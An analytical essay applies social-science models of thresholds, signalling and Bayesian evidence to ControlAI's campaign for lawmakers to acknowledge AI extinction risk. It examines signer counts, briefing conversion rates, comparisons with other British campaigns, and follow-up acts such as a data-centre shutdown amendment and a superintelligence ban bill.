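His own example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, in which everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. He remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the crowds differ in only one person's threshold. He found an equally abrupt change in a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a fixed average of 25. At most about six people end up rioting until the standard deviation passes about 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly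 100.

For ControlAI, this means that support can compound, as Miotti says, but early growth can't show that it will continue. The two groups of ten look identical until the second speaker has spoken. A poll that found lawmakers fairly sympathetic on average wouldn't show it either, because continued growth depends on whether the thresholds have a gap just above the current number of signers. Nobody has measured these thresholds in any parliament.

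The model also provides the best argument for briefing lawmakers one at a time. If a campaigner persuades the most reluctant member of the stalled group of ten, whose threshold is 9, to speak regardless of the others, three lawmakers will be speaking. That is enough for the two with thresholds of 3 to join, then those with thresholds of 4 and 5, and eventually everyone, so one meeting adds eight speakers. In a group with a wider gap, the same meeting would add only one. Campaigners can't tell beforehand which kind of group they face, but if they keep briefing lawmakers, they can get past gaps that would stop a spontaneous movement.

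Friendships can change who joins. Granovetter considers someone who will join a riot once she perceives that half the crowd has joined, when 48 out of 100 people have. If she knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, she perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. A lawmaker might similarly give more weight to her own party, so a list with a few of its members could move her more than a longer list of strangers. Granovetter's colleague also simulated the two crowds with friendships added. For the crowd in which all 100 people had rioted without friendships, the most common result in most versions he tried was one rioter. The crowd that had stalled barely changed and rarely passed five or ten rioters.

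Chance also affects whether collective action spreads. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city where thresholds for joining in, from 0% to 99%, are equally common, about half will contain either nobody willing to start or one starter whom nobody immediately follows. A campaign could therefore succeed in one parliament and fail in another whose members are equally sympathetic on average.

Thresholds are hard to measure in advance, but researchers can try to estimate them afterwards from the order in which people acted. Granovetter describes a study by David Dozier of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated what predicted women's thresholds in 18 of the villages and used the results to forecast adoption in the other five. His forecasts were much better than those from standard methods when his predictors explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse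 when they explained less. Granovetter adds that some of the predictors could not have been measured before the women acted. ControlAI could try the same with dated signatures, but a lawmaker usually signs soon after her briefing, so the order of signatures partly reflects the order of briefings.

Lawmakers may hardly respond to one another. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people in a street who put up their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. If most lawmakers would sign after a good briefing regardless of who else had signed, and most of the rest would never sign, then nearly all their thresholds are 0% or 100% and one signature doesn't lead to more. The list would still grow, at a rate that depended on how often campaigners held meetings. Even if signatures clearly did lead to more signatures, that would be little evidence that votes would lead to more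 votes, because thresholds depend on the situation. A lawmaker who would sign a statement once three colleagues had may need two hundred with her before she defies her party on a ban.

### Concern that lawmakers hide

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran offers an account of where thresholds come from. He distinguishes a person's private preference, the position she would take in a secret ballot, from her public preference, the one she lets others see. He calls a difference between the two preference falsification. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for her public position against the discomfort of hiding what she thinks. The reward for joining a side grows with the number of people already on it, so as the opposition seems to grow, people with weaker and weaker private sympathy for it find it worthwhile to declare their support.

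A small calculation, not taken from Kuran, shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose a lawmaker who speaks about extinction loses 10 units of reputation if nobody else has spoken, and one unit less for each colleague who has. If staying silent causes her 8 units of discomfort, she will speak once two others have. If it causes her only 7, she will wait for three. The same change from 2 to 3 silenced eight lawmakers above. Campaigners can reverse it by using briefings to make her care more, or a list to make speaking less embarrassing.

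Kuran argues that revolutions surprise even the people who lead them because many people hide their dislike of the government, so a slight rise in visible opposition can set off a rapid collapse. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran to be very secure sixteen months before the monarchy ended. A campaign with few visible supporters could likewise have many hidden ones, but campaigners could use this reasoning to excuse any failing campaign. Hidden support is also hard to detect, or these revolutions would not have surprised observers.

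The theory also fits poorly with ControlAI's account of lawmakers. Kuran describes citizens who hide views they already hold, but Miotti and colleagues say that most of the lawmakers they met had never heard anyone explain the extinction risk. If Miotti and colleagues are right, most of the concern comes from briefings rather than from views lawmakers were hiding, and a sudden cascade among unbriefed lawmakers is unlikely. An anonymous survey of unbriefed lawmakers would help test this. Kuran's account would fit if many reported serious worry about extinction. If few did, the campaign would have to create that worry one meeting at a time.

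Preference falsification can also run in the other direction. Once a position becomes popular, people who privately doubt it have a reason to claim they hold it. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters changed sides as his defeat became likely, while those who favored him most held out longest. If ControlAI's list became fashionable, some lawmakers would presumably sign to be in good company. The more strongly earlier signatures attract later ones, the weaker a later signature is as evidence of what the signer believes.

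### Cheap talk

Critics who call signatures cheap talk usually mean that politicians will sign anything. Economists use the term more narrowly. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. (This is the economist Joel Sobel, not the MP Alex Sobel.) The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message itself doesn't change either party's payoff, and the receiver can't check it. How much the receiver learns depends on how closely the two parties' interests align.

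When sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, the sender can tell the whole truth and expect to be believed. The receiver does best to ignore every message if whatever helps one of them hurts the other by the same amount. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* call this outcome "babbling". Sobel and Crawford found that between these extremes, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

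Suppose, for example, that a lawmaker's commitment to preventing extinction is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that only she knows it. A minister wants to estimate it correctly, but she wants his estimate to be 0.1 too high so that he takes her demands more seriously. In the usual version of the model, each of them minds an error in proportion to the square of its distance from the estimate they want. If he believed any number she gave, she would add 0.1, and he would learn to discount it. In the most informative arrangement that can last, she says only "low" when her commitment is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and he responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A lawmaker at exactly 0.3 would like him to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to prefer either word. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even "low" and "high"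 would tell him nothing.

A signature is like the word "high" in this example, because everyone from the mildly interested to the devoted sends the same coarse message. Its value depends on who is reading it. A minister deciding whether to fear a rebellion should discount signatures heavily, since signers gain when he overestimates their resolve. A fellow signer who wants partners for a speech can discount them less, since his interests are much closer to the other signers'. Campaigners are in between, because they want to find future champions but a busy lawmaker may sign partly to end the conversation politely.

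Signing also differs from pure cheap talk because it has some drawbacks for the signer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A British signer attaches her name and photograph to a subject that colleagues may find strange, and an honest person dislikes endorsing something she doesn't believe. These drawbacks were probably greater in late 2024, when almost no legislator had signed anything similar, than after a hundred others had. The British wording, which leaves the warning to others, reduces them further.

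### Costly signals and audience costs

An observer learns more from a costly signal, an act that someone who doesn't mean it is unlikely to take because of what they would lose. The act has to be worth the loss to committed people but not to others. Suppose a committed lawmaker values progress towards a ban at 8 units, while an indifferent one values the publicity at 2. If each would lose 1 unit by signing, both will sign. If each would lose 5 by voting against their party, only the committed lawmaker will do so. Using up a rare chance to introduce a bill or resigning from a government post could work in the same way. How often signers have done such things would have to be checked in the campaign's records.

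Politicians can also be punished later, for backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which the leaders of two states repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers "audience costs", such as the anger of voters at home, and these costs grow as the public confrontation continues. A leader who doesn't intend to fight therefore has a reason to back down early, and each side learns the other's true preferences by seeing whether it stays in.

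A lawmaker's signature could work like this if she were punished for going back on it. For that to happen, she must have promised something definite, and people must notice when she does the opposite and care. The British statement doesn't meet the first condition for a ban, because signers ask only for binding regulation. One who later votes against prohibiting superintelligence has broken no promise. A Canadian signer who did the same would contradict the statement she signed, because it includes a prohibition. The other two conditions depend on journalists, voters and campaigners. Political scientists dispute how strong audience costs are even in international crises, which the public follows far more closely than an online list of signatures. Voters may care more about the policy than about their representative's consistency, and politicians who foresee a penalty can choose vaguer words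 from the start.

### How much a signature should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much stronger a sign of commitment a politically damaging act can be than a signature. As an invented example, suppose 10% of lawmakers are committed, meaning they would accept real political damage to prevent extinction from AI. After a briefing, a committed lawmaker has a 90% chance of signing, and any other lawmaker has a 45% chance. 30% of committed lawmakers, and 1% of the others, would defy their party over the issue. In a group of 1,000 lawmakers, the expected numbers are as follows.

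| | Committed | Others | Total | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lawmakers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Sign the statement | 90 | 405 | 495 | 18% |
| Defy their party | 30 | 9 | 39 | 77% |

About half of the lawmakers sign, and learning that a lawmaker has signed raises the probability that she is committed only from 10% to 18%. The probability stays low because committed lawmakers are only twice as likely as the others to sign, and the others outnumber them nine to one. Committed lawmakers are thirty times as likely as the others to defy their party, so learning that a lawmaker has done so raises the probability from 10% to 77%.

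Here, refusing to sign is stronger evidence about a lawmaker's commitment than signing, because only 10 of the 505 lawmakers who don't sign, or 2%, are committed. Not performing the costly act is weaker evidence, since 70 of the 100 committed lawmakers never perform it. A campaigner with these numbers would stop pursuing the lawmakers who don't sign and watch for costly acts among the 495 who do.

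The example also limits the share of signers who can be committed, regardless of how often uncommitted people sign. If half of all lawmakers sign and 10% are committed, at most 20% of the signers can be committed, even if every committed lawmaker signs. In general, the committed share of signers can't exceed the committed share of everyone asked, divided by the fraction who sign. A higher conversion rate, the share of briefed lawmakers who then sign, makes the list longer but lowers this limit. ControlAI has reported a rate of about one in two. Its staff could answer that 10% is far too low, because a good briefing turns a lawmaker who had never considered extinction into a committed one. If briefings committed half of the lawmakers who attended them, and only those lawmakers signed, every signature would be sincere. The conversion rate alone can't distinguish that case from the one in the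 table above, but what signers do later can.

### When weak signals are public

A signature can create common knowledge that a lawmaker has signed, even if it is weak evidence that the lawmaker is committed. Everyone can know that ten colleagues have signed, and know that everyone else knows it, while also knowing that each of the ten is probably not committed.

Whether such a list changes anyone's behaviour depends on why the next lawmaker has stayed silent. If she fears looking like a crank, she needs respectable colleagues who have said the same thing in public. Each name then counts fully towards her threshold, and it hardly matters whether those colleagues are sincere, because they protect her from ridicule either way.

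If she is waiting for colleagues who will accept political damage alongside her, she is much less likely to have enough of them. Suppose all ten lawmakers have now signed, and each needs at least five of the other nine to be committed. If every signer independently has an 18% chance of being committed, the chance that at least five of the nine are is about 1%. If each had instead defied their party once, the chance would be about 97%. If signers had attended the same persuasive briefing, their commitments wouldn't be independent. That would change both figures, but probably not enough to close the gap.

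A long list of names could make extinction easier to discuss in parliament, as ControlAI argues, and still give ministers little evidence of how many members would vote for a ban, as its critics argue. Experiments on how politicians respond to their colleagues' positions can test the first claim. To judge how their colleagues would vote, lawmakers need to see them do things that an indifferent signer would avoid.

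## Records of the UK campaign: briefings and signatures

By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, including one with the Prime Minister's office. About three policy advisors, from a staff of 9 to 15, briefed UK lawmakers. They began with no contacts in Parliament.

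Anyone can check the number of signers, because ControlAI publishes their names. The number of meetings is harder to check, since MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet. lgonza relied on ControlAI's impact report, its website and private messages from its staff.

### Signers in each chamber

On 16 May 2026 the list on ControlAI's website had 121 entries. Kim Johnson, a Labour MP, appeared twice, so it named 120 people. The list included 32 members of devolved legislatures, the same number that lgonza gives, so the five signers missing from it must all be MPs or peers. ControlAI may have been slow to add them.

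| Chamber | Signers on the list | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 800 | about 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Senedd (Wales) | 9 | 60 | 15.0% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |
| All five | 120 | about 1,730 | about 7% |

Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May, and the Senedd grew from 60 seats to 96. The table uses the membership from before the elections, and some of the 25 Scottish and Welsh signers may have left office since.

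Support is proportionally highest in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which could not pass a national ban. About one in fifteen members of the House of Commons, which could pass one, has signed. A Commons majority is 326, more than seven times the number of MPs who have signed. Ministers have to defend government policy and could hardly sign, so the share is a little higher among MPs who are free to sign.

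One critic counted only 35 MPs when the campaign had 112 signers. That count seems slightly low. ControlAI appears to list people roughly in the order they signed, since Lord Goldsmith, whom it announced as the 90th supporter, is 91st on the list. If so, 39 of the first 112 were MPs. The critic was still right that a headline total of "UK lawmakers" is about three times the number of MPs. The share of MPs has since risen, from 29 of the first 91 people listed to 15 of the next 29.

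### How fast the list grew

ControlAI announced 85 supporters in early November 2025 and reported the 90th on 11 November (ControlAI, 2025). The total passed 100 in the week of 11 December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, and reached 125 by 5 May. On 21 August 2026, ControlAI still claimed "over 125" on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. Miotti has given a figure of more than 130, but he was describing ControlAI's "campaigns", plural, and may have included some signers abroad.

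If the campaign started in November 2024, it gained seven or eight signers a month in its first year and about six a month over the next half-year. Over the summer it probably gained no more than one or two a month. If support compounded, as Miotti expects, the list would have grown faster as it got longer.

Fewer meetings could explain the slowdown. García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025 and more than 140 by about February 2026, when she described the work in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Three months later, the campaign's total was only a little over 160. ControlAI was also focusing more on the ban and may have put less effort into adding names to the older list.

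Lawmakers seem to have signed at about the same rate as ControlAI held meetings. This suggests that they were responding more to the briefings than to each other, like the people in Weber's example who all put up umbrellas because it is raining.

### What the conversion rate measures

About 48.5% of the lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs go on to sign. lgonza says this rate counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began. It excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, and anyone who arrived at a meeting and signed before it started. These exclusions make sense because a briefing can't have persuaded someone who signed without first hearing it.

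The exclusions also show that many signers did not come from briefings. If 48.5% of 160 lawmakers signed, the meetings produced about 78 signers, and the other 47 signed by some other route. (This is a rough estimate, since ControlAI may have briefed several lawmakers at one meeting or met the same lawmaker twice.)

About 50,000 people in Britain subscribe to ControlAI's mailing list, and they have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. lgonza credits these constituents' emails with 5 to 10 of the 47 signers, or about one signer for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Some emails may have had an indirect effect by persuading a lawmaker to accept a meeting.

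lgonza doesn't explain why the remaining signers, about forty of them, signed. Some may have agreed as soon as they read ControlAI's first email. Others may have signed because a colleague had, and if many did, that would be the campaign's best evidence that support spreads from one lawmaker to another. ControlAI could ask them why they signed.

The rate is also weak evidence about lawmakers who never had a briefing. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes that ControlAI began by sending unsolicited messages to all UK lawmakers. The five chambers have around 1,730 members, so fewer than one in ten have had a briefing. Some of the rest may be waiting for a date, but many presumably ignored the invitation and would be harder to persuade. The 78 signers are about 4.5% of everyone ControlAI contacted. The true effect of briefing an average lawmaker is probably between that and 48.5%.

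Because ControlAI invited everyone, it also has no comparable group of uninvited lawmakers, so nobody can tell how many of the 78 would have come to the same view anyway as AI became a bigger news story. lgonza accepts this, but argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because lawmakers had acknowledged the risk so strongly only in Britain. That inference is reasonable, and it is stronger now that Canadian lawmakers have signed a similar statement after ControlAI began to brief them. But a lawmaker can acknowledge the risk without signing anything, and only a search of speeches and articles would show how many did so in countries where nobody was collecting names.

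PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, was also active in Parliament. In October 2025 it screened a documentary there about a Californian AI safety bill. In December it helped to organise a debate on AI safety, and according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. These efforts may have influenced some of the later signers, but they can't explain most of the list, because ControlAI already had 85 supporters by early November.

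### The warning about the word "extinction"

When García Martínez first showed the campaign statement to MPs and their staff, they all told her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". She found this discouraging and admits she sometimes believed it. By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed. One signature would have been enough to refute their prediction, so showing that it was wrong doesn't require a control group or a representative sample.

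The people who warned her may have been right that the word "extinction" puts lawmakers off. About half of those briefed didn't sign, and some of them might have signed a text about "serious risks". The British wording also softens the word by attributing the warning to other people. If ControlAI had shown a random half of lawmakers a version without "extinction", it would know how many signatures it lost by including the word. But even if the word deterred many signatories, that would have been a poor reason to remove it, because a longer list that never mentioned extinction would not have given ControlAI the acknowledgment it wanted.

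When García Martínez gets feedback, she considers how many people gave the same advice, and she wants much more evidence before changing a core message than before changing a detail. This rule served her well here. It could also keep a campaigner using a hopeless message for years, so anyone who follows it should decide in advance how many refusals would justify changing the message.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

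ControlAI has tried to repeat its British campaign abroad with far fewer people. In Canada, one staff member briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, according to lgonza. ControlAI later put the total at more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. That is more than a quarter of the Canadian Parliament, a much larger share than three advisors had reached in Britain.

Miotti says that ControlAI's efforts in every country began with people who had no insider networks and at most a few years' experience of policy. He concludes that the method matters more than rare talent, and that new recruits should do at least as well. Samuel Buteau, who leads the Canadian work, is an imperfect test of that claim. He came from AI research, not politics, but he had spent more than ten years in the field and had worked directly with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, which must help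 his credibility with Canadian politicians. A recruit with no background in either politics or AI would be a better test.

The number of Canadian signers is harder to interpret. On 3 June 2026, ControlAI's Canadian list had 13 entries, 12 for individuals and one for an MP who signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. By 21 August, ControlAI was claiming more than 30 Canadian supporters. The Bloc won 22 seats at the 2025 election, so ControlAI could have reached that figure without any new signatures by counting each Bloc MP. The whole party's endorsement may be worth more than 22 separate ones, because its leaders have presumably agreed to it, but it doesn't show that 22 briefings succeeded.

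The 12 Canadian signatories are about a tenth of the lawmakers briefed in Canada, compared with nearly half in Britain. ControlAI asks much more of Canadian lawmakers, since their statement includes an international prohibition. It also seems to have launched that statement after many of the briefings, so some lawmakers may never have been asked in person to sign it.

Outside Britain, ControlAI has mostly counted meetings. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. In Germany, where ControlAI had one member of staff, its statement had one named supporter in late April. Across all four countries, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and more than 400 by August. These figures are good evidence that a small team can get meetings in several political systems, but almost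 all the evidence that the meetings lead to signatures comes from Britain.

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

To find out whether 125 signers in 16 months is a lot, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns that used various methods. The table shows seven of them, leaving out a Greenpeace campaign that collected pledges from voters. Its last column divides the number of supporters by the years the campaign took and by lgonza's estimate of how many full-time staff worked on winning over lawmakers.

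| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time | Staff | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the campaign statement | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed the Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | about 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
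| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed an Early Day Motion on climate | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | about 50 MPs | about 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group with broad green principles | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |
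| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | 2,300–6,900 |

lgonza finds that ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, roughly as many as the People's Pledge and twice as many as Zero Hour. ControlAI also started with fewer advantages. The People's Pledge had well-connected Labour insiders, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Zero Hour, which lgonza considers the closest match, began after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. ControlAI had no famous supporters, no established organisation behind it and a subject that most lawmakers had never encountered. lgonza concludes that direct briefings recruit lawmakers very efficiently, and that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective causes for donors who worry about extinction from AI.

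The comparison could be biased towards ControlAI, because some ControlAI staff founded the Torchbearer Community, lgonza's group, and ControlAI commented on a draft. But lgonza publishes the figures, so readers can check the calculations. Several results are weaker than they first appear.

How quickly ControlAI recruited signers depends heavily on whom lgonza counts. The totals for the People's Pledge and the Big Ask include only MPs, while ControlAI's also includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signers were MPs, so it recruited roughly 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour also recruited about 35 a year, the People's Pledge 87 and the Big Ask 118. ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and members of devolved legislatures.

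A similar problem affects the comparison with the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which won over about 6.8% of all local councillors. lgonza says that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but appears to have divided all 125 signers by the membership of Westminster alone. Leaving out the 32 signers from devolved legislatures reduces the figure to about 6.6%.

The rate also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, which gives 94 a year. Counting from September, when García Martínez says the briefings began, lowers it to 75. Averages also make young campaigns look faster, because campaigns win their easiest supporters first. Zero Hour's figure covers more than five years, and ControlAI's growth had slowed well before its second anniversary.

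Efficiency is even harder to compare. lgonza writes that ControlAI won more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour. But ControlAI's figure of 31 per staff member falls within Zero Hour's range of 22 to 45, so it is unclear from these figures which did better. ControlAI's count of three staff also leaves out the people who ran its website, media work and email tools. Some of them worked on other countries, but a fair count would include part of their time.

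Supporters of these campaigns also did very different things, and lgonza, rather than independent judges, rated how much commitment each campaign asked for. ControlAI and Zero Hour are both rated "high", although only Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill. The Big Ask is rated "moderate-high" in the table, although lgonza describes signing an Early Day Motion as a low-commitment act in the accompanying text. Ratings by people who didn't know which campaign they were judging would be more convincing.

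lgonza's list of advantages also leaves out an unusual one that ControlAI had from the beginning. The heads of the leading AI companies had already signed a warning about extinction, so its advisors could quote the very people whom a ban would restrain. The governing party had promised binding regulation in its manifesto as well. Few of the other campaigns could borrow so much authority from their opponents.

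Even a perfect comparison of recruitment would not support the conclusion about donors, because lgonza doesn't compare the campaigns' costs or compare ControlAI with any other way of reducing the risk from AI. The eight campaigns were also all well known and relatively successful. Keeping pace with them is impressive, but we can't tell from them how often an ordinary campaign succeeds, or how often one with many signatures achieves its aim.

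In earlier campaigns, the number of signatures was a poor guide to what followed. The People's Pledge had the support of 87 MPs and contributed to the Brexit referendum. Zero Hour had the support of 246 parliamentarians after five and a half years and was still campaigning for its bill. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election because many of its members lost their seats or stood down.

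The Big Ask has the clearest path from signatures to law. Its 412 signers were 64% of all MPs, the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. The campaign also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The People's Pledge had strong public backing too, with 61% of people in favour of a referendum before it started. lgonza notes that both campaigns built support outside Parliament. The two cases fit ControlAI's view that lawmakers need public pressure behind them and suggest that briefings alone would be unlikely to produce a ban, though they can't prove that outside support was decisive.

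A bill usually needs the government's support as well, and ControlAI has had little access to ministers. For the period from late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Many of the industry's meetings were probably about investment or data centres rather than extinction. Still, ministers were regularly meeting companies whose work a ban would restrict, while ControlAI was mostly talking to backbenchers and peers.

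## What signers did after signing

When Alfour reported that 112 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, a critic randomly picked five MPs who had signed and searched for what each had said about AI. The critic found one speech on superintelligence, by Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. For the other four, the critic found nothing or only remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and the effect of data centres on the climate. Even Lake's Facebook page had just one post about meeting ControlAI. The critic guessed that no MP would rank an AI takeover among the five issues they spend most time on.

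The critic also noted that 33 MPs had signed an Early Day Motion on an unrelated AI issue on 3 February 2026, nearly as many as the 35 MPs the critic had counted on ControlAI's list. Perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign almost anything that expresses concern about AI. That is a fair warning about the total, but the spot check is too small to settle much. If one of five randomly chosen MPs has given such a speech, the number among all 35 could be from one to 24 (95% confidence interval).

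Alfour replied that the critic had missed two debates in the House of Lords. The critic apologised for missing them but wasn't impressed, saying that the Lords debate five to ten issues every working day and that better evidence would be many lawmakers making AI takeover a core issue. Another reader had divided political acts into fake and real ones. Alfour answered that he was building a sequence of public acts, each harder than the last. If he is right, signers should keep taking part as the acts get harder, but if the signatures were empty gestures, signers should drop out as soon as an act requires them to give something up.

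### Speeches, articles and questions

After signing, a lawmaker can say the same thing in their own words, at the risk of ridicule or a hostile interview. By spring 2026, ControlAI had counted 21 such declarations by lawmakers it had briefed in Britain, and about 120 lawmakers had signed. That is roughly one declaration for every six signers, close to the critic's one in five. Fewer than one in six signers may have spoken out, since one lawmaker can make several declarations and some of the speakers may never have signed.

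Some politicians have gone well beyond the statement's wording. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a member of the governing party complains that the government has not yet introduced its promised bill, and wants that bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a retiring peer who once had access to secret information about nuclear war calls superintelligent AI a threat of similar scale. The Labour author risked annoying party colleagues. The peer had no career left to damage, but also had one less motive to be insincere because there was no career to advance.

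Written questions to ministers take even less effort, and the answers show how little they can achieve. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a peer's question about superintelligent AI and national security. Three weeks later another minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered an MP's question about monitoring and regulating superintelligence. Both ministers used the same sentence, acknowledging "considerable debate and uncertainty" and accepting that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

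The two Lords debates in January 2026 began with different topics, one with extinction risk and the other with a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour credits ControlAI's campaign with both, but neither he nor lgonza says how many peers spoke. Peers never face voters, so giving a speech requires little of them beyond the time to prepare it. The debates probably mattered more for creating common knowledge among the peers who attended.

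### An amendment to shut down data centres

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs proposed an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. It is known as NC12, short for "new clause 12". Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed that regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

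- something has compromised an important computer network,
- an AI system caused this or contributed to it,
- there is a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, meaning large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving the order. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and failing to do so would be a crime. Companies could challenge some of the government's actions in the High Court.

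NC12 mentions superintelligence only in its last lines. The minister would have to report every six months on possible causes of the emergencies it covers, including the development of AI that can escape human oversight. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that this defines superintelligence and could be the first legal definition of it. But NC12 describes a broader group of dangerous systems, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", without specifying what distinguishes those from the rest. Nor does it contain the word "extinction". An MP who worried only about criminals using AI to shut down hospitals could support nearly all of NC12, because the emergency powers also apply when an AI is not acting autonomously.

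Seven of Sobel's 11 co-sponsors were Labour MPs, two were Conservatives, one was an independent and one was Lake. At least four of the twelve backers also supported ControlAI's statement: Sobel, Lake, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne. lgonza names the last two as signers. About 7% of MPs were on ControlAI's list in May, so a random group of twelve MPs would include about one signer on average, and four or more less than 1% of the time. Signing and sponsoring are clearly associated, but the overlap doesn't show that signing came first, since ControlAI's list doesn't include signature dates.

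Sponsoring the amendment carried little political risk. Opposition MPs often propose changes to government bills, so Lake and the two Conservatives risked nothing with their own parties. A Labour MP might irritate the whips, who enforce party discipline. But Labour had already suspended and readmitted three of the backers, McDonnell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan, after rebellions on other issues. An observer therefore learns less about them from one more disagreement with the leadership than they would about a loyalist hoping for promotion.

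The Commons debated the cybersecurity bill on 16 June, with NC12 grouped among many other proposals (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The opening speakers promoted their own amendments, on matters such as retailers, American cloud providers and sharing data with China. The kill switches they discussed were ones hidden in imported Chinese equipment. Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the same title (2026) lists three votes that day. In one, MPs rejected a proposal for a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77, although it had supporters from several parties.

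NC12 almost certainly failed. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises ten gaps in Britain's safeguards that a Commons select committee listed in November. One is the lack of powers to restrict or halt unsafe AI. Those powers were much of what NC12 would have provided.

Two peers on ControlAI's list, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed a smaller change when the cybersecurity bill reached the Lords. They proposed adding the words "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions, according to UK Parliament's amendment paper. They said they wanted to find out whether the definition already covered generative AI, so the amendment is weak evidence of how far either would go to prevent superintelligence.

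### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel went much further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also restrict the technologies that lead to it, punish offenders with large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

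Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. MPs have to wait for a slot, but one comes up about twice a week while the Commons is sitting. Places in the ballot for private members' bills are much scarcer. Only 20 MPs win one each session, and those near the top get real debating time. Sobel therefore gave up less than an MP who used a high ballot place for the same bill. He did, however, contradict his own party's government by name and on the record, and in about six months he has produced an amendment, a bill and several articles on the subject.

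Sobel talks mainly about security. In the speech, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, he called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and said Britain could not be sovereign if it allowed one. In an article about the campaign, he asks the government to treat superintelligence as a national security threat. He has also said it could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. These are strong claims in his own words, but they don't extend to human extinction, the risk that ControlAI's campaign is about.

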